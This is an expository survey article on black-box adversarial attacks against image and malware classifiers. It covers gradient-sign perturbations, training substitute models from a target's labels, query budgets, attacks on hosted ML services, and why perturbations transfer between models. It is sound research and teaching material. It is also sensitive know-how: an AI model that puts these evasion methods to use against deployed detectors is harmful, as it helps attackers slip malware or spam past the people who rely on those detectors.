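# Substitute-model attacks on black-box classifiers, and why attacks by query alone grow costly in high dimensions

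## What can an attacker do who sees only a classifier's answers?

A substitute-model attack tries to fool a machine-learning classifier, the *target*, whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker trains or obtains another model for the same task, called the *substitute* or, in many papers, the surrogate, and uses it to find small changes to an input that cause a mistake. The attacker then submits the changed input to the target, hoping it will make the same mistake. In the main alternative, which needs no second model, the attacker sends the target a series of trial inputs and uses its answers to guide the search for one it misclassifies. Researchers have studied both methods mostly on image classifiers, though the makers of spam filters and malware detectors face the same problem.

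### Inputs and perturbation budgets

A classifier is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\{1,\dots,k\}$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns one of $k$ classes. Most classifiers first compute a score for each class, typically a probability, and return the class with the highest score. For a picture, the $d$ numbers are the pixel values, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A grey picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, so the *input dimension* $d$ grows with the picture's area.

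*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input altered so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but the classifier no longer does. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original input, $y$ its correct class and $\delta$ the change, or perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds when $f(x+\delta)\neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when $f(x+\delta)$ is a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. Some papers compare the new answer with the true class, while others, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), compare it with the classifier's original answer. The two definitions agree when the classifier classifies $x$ correctly, and *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, found that evaluations generally start from such inputs.

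A *perturbation budget* puts a number on "slightly". The first common budget limits the largest change to any one component, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$. The other limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. For any perturbation

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

The left side is an equality when only one component changes, and the right side is an equality when every component changes by the same amount. Because the formula contains $\sqrt d$, the conversion between the budgets depends on the size of the picture. In most of their experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed pixel values by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, because viewers see such a change as faint noise, if they notice it at all. The last column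 below converts that budget into Euclidean length.

| Image set | Picture | $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | Length if every component changes by 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs); traffic signs | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet | 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 518 | 32.5 |

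A Euclidean budget of 1.8 therefore allows a visible change to every pixel of a digit image, but spread evenly over a larger ImageNet picture, it changes each pixel by less than one step of the pixel scale. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the length by $\sqrt d$, which gives a typical change per pixel. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the name ImageNet refers both to a collection of some 14 million pictures and to a much-used subset with 1,000 classes. Experiments on classifiers nearly always use the subset.

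Neither budget measures how similar two images look to people. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopt the per-component budget as a natural choice and leave richer notions of visual similarity to later research.

### Gradient sign attacks

Random changes within these budgets seldom do much harm. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51 per cent. Perturbations they computed for a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero, with a typical change per pixel of only about 0.06. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, and the gradient gives that direction.

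Let $J(x,y)$ be the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class $y$. The gradient $g=\nabla_xJ(x,y)$ lists, for each of the $d$ components, how fast the loss rises when that component increases. For a small perturbation the loss goes up by roughly $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under a per-component budget the attacker can maximise each term of this sum separately, by moving component $i$ the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

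$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y)\big).$$

If the attacker limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, the best step is along the gradient itself. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny changes add up. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs. If the average magnitude of a weight is $m$, the sign perturbation moves the score by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows in proportion to $d$ even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $m$, the attacker can move the score 192 times as far on an ImageNet picture of 224 pixels a side as on an MNIST digit. (In practice $m$ may differ, so the factor is only illustrative.) If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, positive and negative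 terms mostly cancel, and for weights of similar magnitude the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$. An attacker who knows the gradient can therefore move the score about $\sqrt d$ times as far as one who guesses, or 28 times for MNIST and 388 times for ImageNet.

Neural networks are not linear models, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) hypothesises that they behave linearly enough for the argument to carry over. Its measurements are consistent with this. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ on MNIST, one step produced errors on 99.9 per cent of inputs to a simple linear classifier and on 89.4 per cent of inputs to a neural network. This $\varepsilon$ is generous, since it lets each pixel change by a quarter of the full range, but the paper defends it because MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank.

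A single step trusts the gradient at $x$ over the whole distance $\varepsilon$. Kurakin and colleagues took many short steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

$$x_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x_n,y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0=x.$$

The clipping operation keeps each component within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the pixel range. The step size $\alpha$ was one unit of the pixel scale, and the attack ran for 20 iterations at a budget of 16. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and Inception v3, a 2015 network, the one-step method roughly halved accuracy even at the smallest budget, but larger budgets added little until the changes became very large. The iterated method lowered accuracy further than the one-step method at every budget below 48.

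Mądry and colleagues start the same procedure from a random point inside the perturbation budget and call it projected gradient descent. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around a single image and reached almost the same final loss each time. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss, though their evidence came only from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

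Both formulas contain $\nabla_xJ$. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss back through every layer, multiplying by each layer's weights. The fast method needs one such pass, and the iterated method needs one per step. An outsider doesn't have the weights, so they can't compute the gradient this way.

### Levels of access

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the target. An attacker with *full access*, or white-box access, has the architecture and the weights and can run the formulas above directly. An attacker with *score access* can submit inputs and receive the class probabilities, while one with *label access* receives only the winning class. Some attackers have no access at all before the real attempt. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware for a victim's machine and cannot try it on the victim's detector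 first. *Black-box access* here means only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, so it covers both scores and labels. Many papers also use "black-box" for attackers with no access, so readers have to check which is meant. The taxonomy from the American standards institute, NIST (2025), puts black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

A *query* is one input submitted to the classifier and the answer received. Queries cost money, take time and may attract notice, so surveys such as *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) grade attacks by the number of queries as well as the size of the perturbation. *Dashed Line Defense* defines a successful attack as one that finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget using no more than $n$ queries.

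An attacker learns much more from scores than from labels. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.93 to 0.91 after a small change to the input, the attacker knows that the change helps, and two nearby queries are enough to estimate the slope roughly. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the hypothesis that an attacker with class probabilities is only slightly weaker than one with full access. A label stays the same under almost every small change, so it is informative only near the decision boundary, the surface in input space that separates one class from another. Attacks that use only labels often need up to tens of thousands of closely similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

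Commercial services tend to fall between the two levels and return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for this case among those they reviewed. They adapted a stronger attack to it, but even that did worse than an existing attack that uses labels alone. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so having them cannot be a disadvantage. This result therefore seems to reflect a gap in the research as of 2023.

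### Two routes without the target's gradient

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute gradients on a substitute model, or can query the target and work without exact gradients. On the substitute route, the attacker runs a gradient sign attack on a model of their own, to which they have full access, and submits the result to the target. An adversarial example *transfers* when it is made on one model and also fools another, and the *transfer rate* is the share of examples made on the substitute that the target misclassifies. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a version in which the attacker sends the target no queries while constructing the example. An attacker who can query may also train the substitute on the target's answers, as in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides query attacks into those that estimate the gradient from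 the scores of slightly modified inputs and those that try random changes and keep the ones that help. Some attacks combine the two routes by using a substitute to choose which queries to send.

The substitute route goes back at least to Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, who attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. In the "limited knowledge" scenario the attacker knew this representation and the type of classifier, but had neither the trained model nor its training data. What the attacker did have was 100 files from the same source as the target's 500 training files. The attacker labelled the 100 files by querying the target, trained a surrogate on them, and followed the surrogate's gradient to decide which keywords to add to a malicious file.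 (Removing keywords risks breaking the file, so the attack only added them.)

An attacker with full knowledge could get a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords, and the attacker with the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often. Results were similar when Biggio and colleagues trained the surrogate on the files' true labels, because the target classified nearly all of those files correctly anyway. So the attack depended much more on having files from the right source than on the target's answers. The setting was also easy, with few inputs and simple classifiers. Neural networks were harder to evade until Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that drew the altered file towards known harmless ones.

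Szegedy and colleagues made the corresponding observation for images in the same year, without framing it as an attack. They split the MNIST training set into halves of 30,000 digits and trained networks of the same design on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network every time fooled the second on only 5.9 per cent of the digits, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from a typical 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the figure rose to 43 per cent, while noise of that size reached only 2.7 per cent. The smallest perturbation that fools a model stops just past that model's decision boundary, and another network's boundary will usually lie somewhat elsewhere, so an attacker who relies on transfer has reason to use the largest perturbation allowed. Biggio and colleagues gave similar advice because a defender can undo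 a bare crossing of the boundary by slightly moving the detector's threshold.

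## How is a substitute model trained from the target's answers?

Biggio and colleagues needed only 100 files to train their surrogate, but image classifiers usually learn from tens of thousands of labelled pictures, and few outsiders have that many. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, final version 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed how an attacker could start with about a hundred pictures, generate many more from them, and use the target to label them all. Their attacker sees only the labels the target returns and doesn't know its architecture or training data. Like any customer, the attacker does know what kind of input the target takes and which classes it can return.

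### The training loop

Let $O(x)$ be the label that the target returns for an input $x$, and let $F_c(x)$ be the probability that the substitute $F$ gives to class $c$. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The attacker collects a small starting set, for instance ten images of each digit, and chooses an architecture that suits the input. For images this is normally a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small filters across the whole picture.
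2. The attacker queries the target with every image in the set that has no label yet and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains the substitute from scratch on the labelled set.
4. From each image $x$ in the set the attacker makes a new one, $x'=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xF_{O(x)}(x)\big)$, and adds it to the set.
5. The attacker returns to step 2, and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

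The derivatives of all $k$ class probabilities with respect to all $d$ inputs form a matrix called the Jacobian. Step 4 uses the row of this matrix for the label the target assigned, so the method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. For digits, the step size $\lambda$ was 0.1, a tenth of the pixel range. The attacker computes the gradient on the substitute, so only labelling the new images requires queries to the target.

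An attacker cannot label every possible image, and substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained on random noise failed to learn. They instead added images in directions where the target's output varies. Where the output is flat, one label also covers the neighbouring points, but where it changes quickly, the attacker needs more labels to trace the change. The attacker cannot see how the target's output varies, so they estimate it from the substitute's gradient. This estimate should improve with each round.

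The sign in step 4 is the opposite of what one might expect. The usual training loss is $J(x,y)=-\log F_y(x)$, so

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xF_y(x)\big)=-\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y)\big).$$

With a positive $\lambda$, step 4 is therefore a fast gradient sign step taken backwards, towards images that the substitute classifies as $O(x)$ with more confidence. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the added points in the same way. This step tends to move away from the substitute's nearest boundary, which seems at odds with the aim of copying the target's decision boundaries. But the early substitutes are poor. The first one in the main digit experiment classified only 25 per cent of test images correctly, so its predictions presumably often differed from the target's labels, and each difference gives the next round of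 training an error to correct.

*Transferability in Machine Learning*, by three of the same researchers, improved the rule by reversing the sign of the step every $\tau$ rounds:

$$\lambda_\rho=\lambda\,(-1)^{\lfloor\rho/\tau\rfloor},$$

where $\rho$ counts the rounds. In the negative rounds the new images are ordinary fast gradient sign perturbations of the current substitute, with a small budget, and these do head for its boundary. With $\tau=3$, a neural-network substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 89.28 per cent of test digits after nine rounds, up from 78.01 per cent with a fixed sign. The researchers suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range, where clipping interferes with them. Searching towards the boundary as well as away from it may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

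### How many queries the loop needs

Each round doubles the substitute's training set. The attacker keeps the labels already obtained, so the total number of queries equals the final size of the set, which is $n\cdot2^{\rho}$ for $n$ starting images and $\rho$ doublings. Starting with 100 images, six doublings take 6,400 queries, compared with the 50,000 images in the MNIST training set. Starting with 150 images, they take 9,600. Ten doublings of the original 100 images take 102,400 queries, about twice the number of images used to train the target.

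To prevent this, *Transferability in Machine Learning* stops the doubling after $\sigma$ rounds. In each later round the attacker picks $\kappa$ images at random and makes new ones from those alone. The total becomes

$$n\cdot2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma).$$

For $n=100$, $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take $800+2{,}800=3{,}600$ queries instead of 102,400. Each round after the third adds 400 queries.

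The random choice uses reservoir sampling, an algorithm that selects $\kappa$ items from a list, giving each item the same chance, without needing to know the list's length in advance. The first $\kappa$ items fill the reservoir. For each later item, at position $i$ in the list, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to $i$. If the number is at most $\kappa$, the new item replaces the reservoir item at that position. An attacker who has the whole list could use any other method that gives each item an equal chance, because the cap on new images reduces the number of queries regardless of how the images are chosen.

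The attacker needs few queries because the substitute only has to approximate the target. Papernot and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack that recovered a model's parameters by solving equations. That attack took 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a network with one hidden layer. Their method used 2,000 queries to train substitutes with more than 100,000 parameters, though with a weaker guarantee of accuracy.

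### Attacks on hosted models

MetaMind ran an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues created their own target by uploading 50,000 MNIST digits to the service. After 36 hours, they had access to a neural network with 94.97 per cent accuracy, but could not see its design or weights. They trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and a second from 100 digits they drew by hand on a laptop's trackpad, in case the first had benefited from the similarity between MNIST's training and test images. After six rounds of training, they altered all 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3 and submitted them to MetaMind.

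| Starting set | Substitute's accuracy before augmentation | After six rounds | Transfer rate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

Using hand-drawn digits lowered the substitute's accuracy by 14 points but its transfer rate by less than 6 points. As the perturbation budget grew, the target classified most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s.

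The same researchers also used Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services to train classifiers on MNIST. Both classifiers reached about 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers discarded the probabilities that Amazon's classifier returned and kept only the labels. Starting from 100 test images, they trained neural-network and logistic-regression substitutes. Logistic regression is a linear model that converts weighted sums of the inputs into class probabilities. The table gives the share of altered digits that each target misclassified at a budget of 0.3.

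| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (alternating sign, reservoir sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The paper's headline figures, 96.19 per cent for Amazon and 88.94 per cent for Google, come from the logistic regression after only 800 queries, when it beat the network on both targets. Papernot and colleagues attribute its advantage on Amazon to the target also being a logistic regression, as Amazon's documentation described it. That may not explain its advantage on Google, because they could not find out what technique Google used. A small model may need fewer labels, since the logistic regressions' agreement with their targets levelled off after three or four rounds. Amazon's model was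 also an easy target, as Goodfellow and colleagues' results for a linear classifier would suggest.

The budgets in these experiments were large. At 0.3, every pixel can move by nearly a third of its range, almost five times Kurakin and colleagues' usual budget for photographs, and the Euclidean length of the change can reach 8.4. The researchers considered the digits still legible. Transfer rates fell steeply at smaller budgets. Against a target run on the researchers' own machine, with the same architecture as the substitute, the rate was 85.22 per cent at 0.5 and 22.35 per cent at 0.25. The rates also include digits that the targets would have misclassified unaltered, roughly 5 to 8 per cent of the total.

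For a harder task, the team trained their own target on 35,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each photograph has about four times as many inputs as a digit image, so the team started with more of them, 1,000 for two substitutes and 500 for a third. Doubling these sets six times would take 64,000 and 32,000 queries respectively, and the larger sets would then exceed the target's own training set. The target misclassified 64.24 to 69.03 per cent of the altered signs at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

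Papernot and colleagues observed that budgets below 0.3 worked better on signs than on digits, and attributed this to the larger number of inputs. However, the two budgets are in different units, because the researchers had divided the sign images' pixel values by their standard deviation. That deviation cannot exceed half the pixel range, so a budget of 0.3 on signs is at most 0.15 of the range, compared with 0.3 on digits. If anything, the traffic-sign result is more impressive than its lower rates make it look.

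### What makes a good substitute

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact architecture. Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes of different designs to imitate one digit classifier and compared their transfer rates at a budget of 0.4. The substitute with the target's own design reached 75.74 per cent. Five others with at least one convolutional layer reached 61.17 to 65.95 per cent, though their other layers varied in number and size. The three with no convolutional layers reached 43.48 to 54.45 per cent. An attacker who knows that the inputs are images would choose a convolutional network anyway.

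The kind of model used as the substitute matters more than the details of its design. *Transferability in Machine Learning* also tried support vector machines, which separate classes with flat boundaries placed as far as possible from the training examples. These substitutes needed a slightly different rule for adding images. They agreed with a support vector machine target on 79.80 per cent of test digits, but with neural-network and logistic-regression targets on only 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes.

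Once the attacker has a suitable kind of model, its accuracy poorly predicts how well its adversarial examples transfer. The traffic-sign substitute that started from 500 images was 60.12 per cent accurate, while the other two substitutes were 71.42 per cent accurate, yet its examples transferred about as well or better. For digits, tripling the step size $\lambda$ changed the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3 per cent but cut transfer at a budget of 0.25 from 22.35 to 10.82 per cent.

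Across the nine digit substitutes, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.88, but almost all of it comes from four networks. The three without convolution did badly on both measures, and the one with the target's design did best on both. Among the other five, the correlation is slightly negative. Accuracy depends only on the substitute's labels, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses the substitute's gradient, and perturbations transfer best when that gradient resembles the target's.

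How the adversarial examples are made seems to matter less. Besides the fast gradient sign method, the team tried one that changes a few pixels by a large amount. When the total change was the same, neither method's examples transferred consistently better than the other's. Changing 7 per cent of the pixels by the full range fooled the target on an average of 15 per cent of digits, and changing 29 per cent of them raised this to 56 per cent.

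### Photographs, and the value of probabilities

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested the same label-only method on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and frogs. The targets were four generative classifiers, which learn what the images of each class look like and choose the class that makes the given image most probable. The photograph test used 1,577 images that every model had classified correctly and allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Adversarial examples made from the substitutes fooled the substitutes almost every time and the targets 21 to 34 per cent of the time. An attacker with full access to the targets fooled them on 34 to 86 per cent of the photographs.

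These rates are far below the 84 per cent that Papernot and colleagues reported for MetaMind, even though a change of 0.1 is large for a photograph. The photographs are not the only reason, because the label-only attack also fooled the same kinds of target on only 32 to 52 per cent of MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.3. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between generative classifiers and ordinary ones, in either direction, which they attribute to differences in decision boundaries. The method can therefore do badly against an unusual type of target, but the study is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers of photographs.

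The same experiments give a rough idea of what class probabilities add. Li and colleagues gave a second attacker the target's entire training set and trained its substitute on the target's probabilities instead of its labels. This lowered the targets' accuracy by a further 1 to 22 points on digits and 2 to 19 points on photographs, depending on the target and the attack. The gain reflects both advantages, so the probabilities alone may have contributed much less.

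### Targets that hide or lack a gradient

Wiyatno and colleagues point out that only the substitute has to be differentiable, because the attacker never computes a gradient on the target. This makes substitutes useful against defences that hide the target's gradient. One such defence, defensive distillation, trains a network so that its output hardly changes near the training images, which makes the gradients there very small. Papernot and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed against such a network even with full access to it. The method succeeded, whatever the strength of the distillation, when they used an undefended substitute trained on the network's labels.

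Their results for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, depended on the size of the changes in those examples. When the target was trained with changes of 0.15 per pixel, a direct attack with a budget of 0.3 fooled it on 10.12 per cent of digits, but an attack through a substitute fooled it on 38.54 per cent. When the target was trained with changes of 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.31 per cent at the same budget. The researchers conclude that training against very small changes merely hides the gradient, while training against larger ones gives real protection. But their direct attack took a single step, so an attacker with full access could probably have fooled the target more often with an iterated method.

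Some targets have no gradient. A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on individual pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the most similar training images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* trained neural-network substitutes for both, and for three other kinds of target, starting from 100 digits each. The table gives the percentage of test digits on which the substitute and the target agreed after nine rounds.

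| Method | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sign | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Alternating sign | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Alternating sign, reservoir sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |

Reservoir sampling saves more than 90% of the queries but lowers the substitute's agreement with the target by 3 to 12 points. For support vector machines and decision trees, the two refinements together do worse than the original method. Trees are the hardest target to imitate, and the researchers suggest this may be because they have no gradient. That cannot be the whole explanation, because nearest-neighbour classifiers have no gradient either and were not as hard to imitate. A tree's boundaries consist of many small steps parallel to the axes, which may be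 hard for a smooth network to reproduce.

A decision tree can still be vulnerable when the substitute agrees with it poorly. In a separate experiment with models trained on the full MNIST training set, a decision tree misclassified 87.42 per cent of the adversarial examples made to fool a logistic regression model.

Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that differs even more from the substitute. Their main target, WiSARD, is a weightless neural network, which stores patterns in memory tables instead of learning numerical weights. It compares each pixel with a few thresholds and collects the resulting bits into groups. For each class, it counts how many of these groups also occurred in that class's training images, and it picks the class with the highest count. Changing a pixel has no effect unless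 its value crosses a threshold.

One attacker trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers to imitate the scores that the target, a classifier called WiSARD, gave to MNIST images, then attacked that network with four gradient methods at a perturbation budget of 0.15. The attacks fooled the substitute on 89 to 95 per cent of the images that WiSARD classified correctly. Of those successful examples, 4 to 9 per cent also fooled WiSARD when it used one threshold per pixel, and 24 to 40 per cent when it used six. These rates look higher than they would under Papernot and colleagues' counting, because they include only examples that had already fooled the substitute. The attacker also had WiSARD's scores and the original MNIST images, which made the attack easier than one with only the target's labels and a hundred pictures.

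Coutinho and colleagues explain the effect of the thresholds by calculating how many pixels the attacker can push across one. With $b$ evenly spaced thresholds, the lowest is at $1/(b+1)$. A pixel with value 0 can cross it within the budget only if $1/(b+1)\le0.15$, which requires $b\ge6$. Since 81 per cent of MNIST test pixels are exactly 0, the attacker can affect only 10.3 per cent of all pixels with four thresholds, but every pixel with six. Yet the highest transfer rate rose only from 31 per cent with four thresholds to 40 per cent with six, so the number of pixels within reach explains only part of the difference.

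Despite the low transfer rates, WiSARD was vulnerable to a direct search that used the target's scores. With at most 5,000 trial changes per image, the search fooled it on 62 per cent of images with one threshold and 95 per cent with six. The search had a Euclidean budget of 3, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the substitute missed many perturbations that would have worked.

The same team tried substitutes against weightless detectors of network intrusions and, unusually, compared the resulting perturbations with random ones of the same size. At a budget of 0.3, the substitute's perturbations reduced WiSARD's accuracy by an average of 36 points over three data sets. Random ones reduced it by 24 points, so about two thirds of the damage required no substitute. The altered records may not correspond to network traffic that a real attacker could send.

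## Why does a perturbation made on one model fool another?

In all these attacks, the attacker uses the gradient of one model to make a perturbation and hopes that it also works on another. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) calculated how much of the perturbation's effect should carry over if it is small enough to treat the target's loss as linear.

### Gradient size and gradient alignment

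Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input and $\hat g$ the gradient of the substitute's loss. Under a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the best step against the substitute is $\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. This step raises the target's loss by approximately

$$g^\top\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,R,\qquad R=\frac{g^\top\hat g}{\|g\|_2\,\|\hat g\|_2}.$$

$R$ is the *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The size of the substitute's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. An attacker with full access to the target would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, and $R$ is the fraction of that increase that the transferred perturbation achieves. At an alignment of 0.2, the perturbation must be five times as large to raise the loss by the same amount. If the alignment is negative, the perturbation makes the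 target more confident in the correct class.

If each component of the perturbation can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker uses $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ and the target's loss rises by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|s_i$, where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the substitute's and target's gradients have the same sign at component $i$ and $-1$ if they differ. Matching signs therefore matter most at components where the target's gradient is large in magnitude.

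The formula also implies that a target with small gradients is hard to fool through any substitute. Demontis and colleagues add a factor missing from the formula, the variability of the substitute's loss. They define it as the variance of the loss at a given input when the attacker retrains the substitute on other samples from the same source. If retraining changes the loss surface a lot, an attack may find a maximum that exists only on the attacker's substitute.

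### Why simpler substitutes transfer better

To test these ideas, Demontis and colleagues trained targets on 5,900 MNIST images of 8s and 9s, and substitutes on another 5,900. The attacker used the true labels and sent no queries. They used five learning methods, including logistic regression, support vector machines and a small neural network. With each method, they trained one model with strong regularisation, which penalises complexity and produces a smoother function, and one with little or none. They repeated the experiment ten times.

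At a Euclidean budget of 1, the weakly regularised targets had larger gradients and made more errors under a full-access attack. As substitutes, the strongly regularised models did better on average across the targets. The p-values are below 0.01 for all five methods in both comparisons. Given the test used, this means the ordering held in all ten repetitions, but the p-values do not measure the size of the gap. Strongly regularised substitutes transferred about as well when the attacker had only a fifth of the data (1,180 digits).

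A weakly regularised model fits peculiarities of its training sample, which create bumps in its loss surface. The attack stops at a bump close to the original image, but a model trained on other images lacks that bump. Fooling a smoother substitute takes a larger change, in a direction that is more likely to raise other models' loss too. This may help to explain why Papernot and colleagues' logistic regression beat their neural network as a substitute after 800 queries.

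An attacker can also overfit a perturbation to a good substitute by optimising it too much. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, replacing one gradient sign step with ten raised the success rate on the substitute, a ResNet-50, from 49.2 to 99.6 per cent, but lowered it on VGG-16, another convolutional network, from 54.6 to 36.5 per cent. It is less clear whether looking for adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss surface helps, and *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results.

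Demontis and colleagues found that alignment correlates with the ratio between the target's error under transfer and its error under a full-access attack, as the formula suggests. They also report that alignment correlates with the similarity of the perturbations computed on the two models, but this is weaker evidence because the best Euclidean perturbation for a linear model points along the gradient. The attacker can't calculate $R$ without the target's gradient, so the practical advice is indirect, namely to use a strongly regularised substitute.

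The results were similar for Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 possible features to a program. The exception was the random forest, a collection of decision trees, which was easy to fool on digits but much harder to fool on malware. Gradient alignment plays no role here because trees have no gradients. One of the digit trees tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross many such thresholds by accident, while one that changes a few features will not.

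### How much agreement is enough?

A simple example, meant as an illustration and not as a description of real networks, shows how little alignment an attacker may need. Take the linear model from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, with $d$ inputs, and give every weight the same magnitude $m$. The substitute has the right sign for each weight with probability $p$, independently of the others. A sign perturbation made on the substitute then moves the target's score in the harmful direction by

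$$\varepsilon m\sum_{i=1}^{d}s_i,\qquad\text{which averages}\qquad \varepsilon m\,d\,(2p-1).$$

A perturbation with random signs typically moves the score by $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$. The transferred perturbation moves it $(2p-1)\sqrt d$ times as far. The table gives this multiple for three image sizes.

| Input dimension | $p=0.51$ | $p=0.55$ | $p=0.75$ | $p=1$ (full access) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
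| 784 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 14 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 28 | 55 |
| 150,528 | 7.8 | 39 | 194 | 388 |

With $p=0.55$, the substitute is barely better than a coin toss on any one weight, and the average alignment is only $2p-1=0.1$. On an ImageNet picture, its perturbation still has about 39 times the effect of noise of the same size, so a perturbation can transfer between two models with little alignment.

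However, the perturbation does only a tenth of the damage that an attacker with full access could do, and the fraction is the same for larger images. If an attacker with full access would need to change pixels by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, a transfer attack needs a change of about 10, which is within the usual limit of 16. Transfer fails when the attacker with full access would need a change of 3, because it would then need about 30.

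Real models break all three assumptions. Unequal weights reduce the multiple somewhat, to about 31 if the weights follow a normal distribution and agreement doesn't depend on their size. If the models agree more often on the large weights, which seems likely, the multiple rises again.

Independence is less realistic, because neighbouring pixels tend to have related weights. If the 150,528 components formed only 100 equal blocks, and the models agreed or disagreed on each block as a whole, the average effect would be the same. But the perturbation would push the score the wrong way about 13 per cent of the time, whereas with independent components it would almost never do so.

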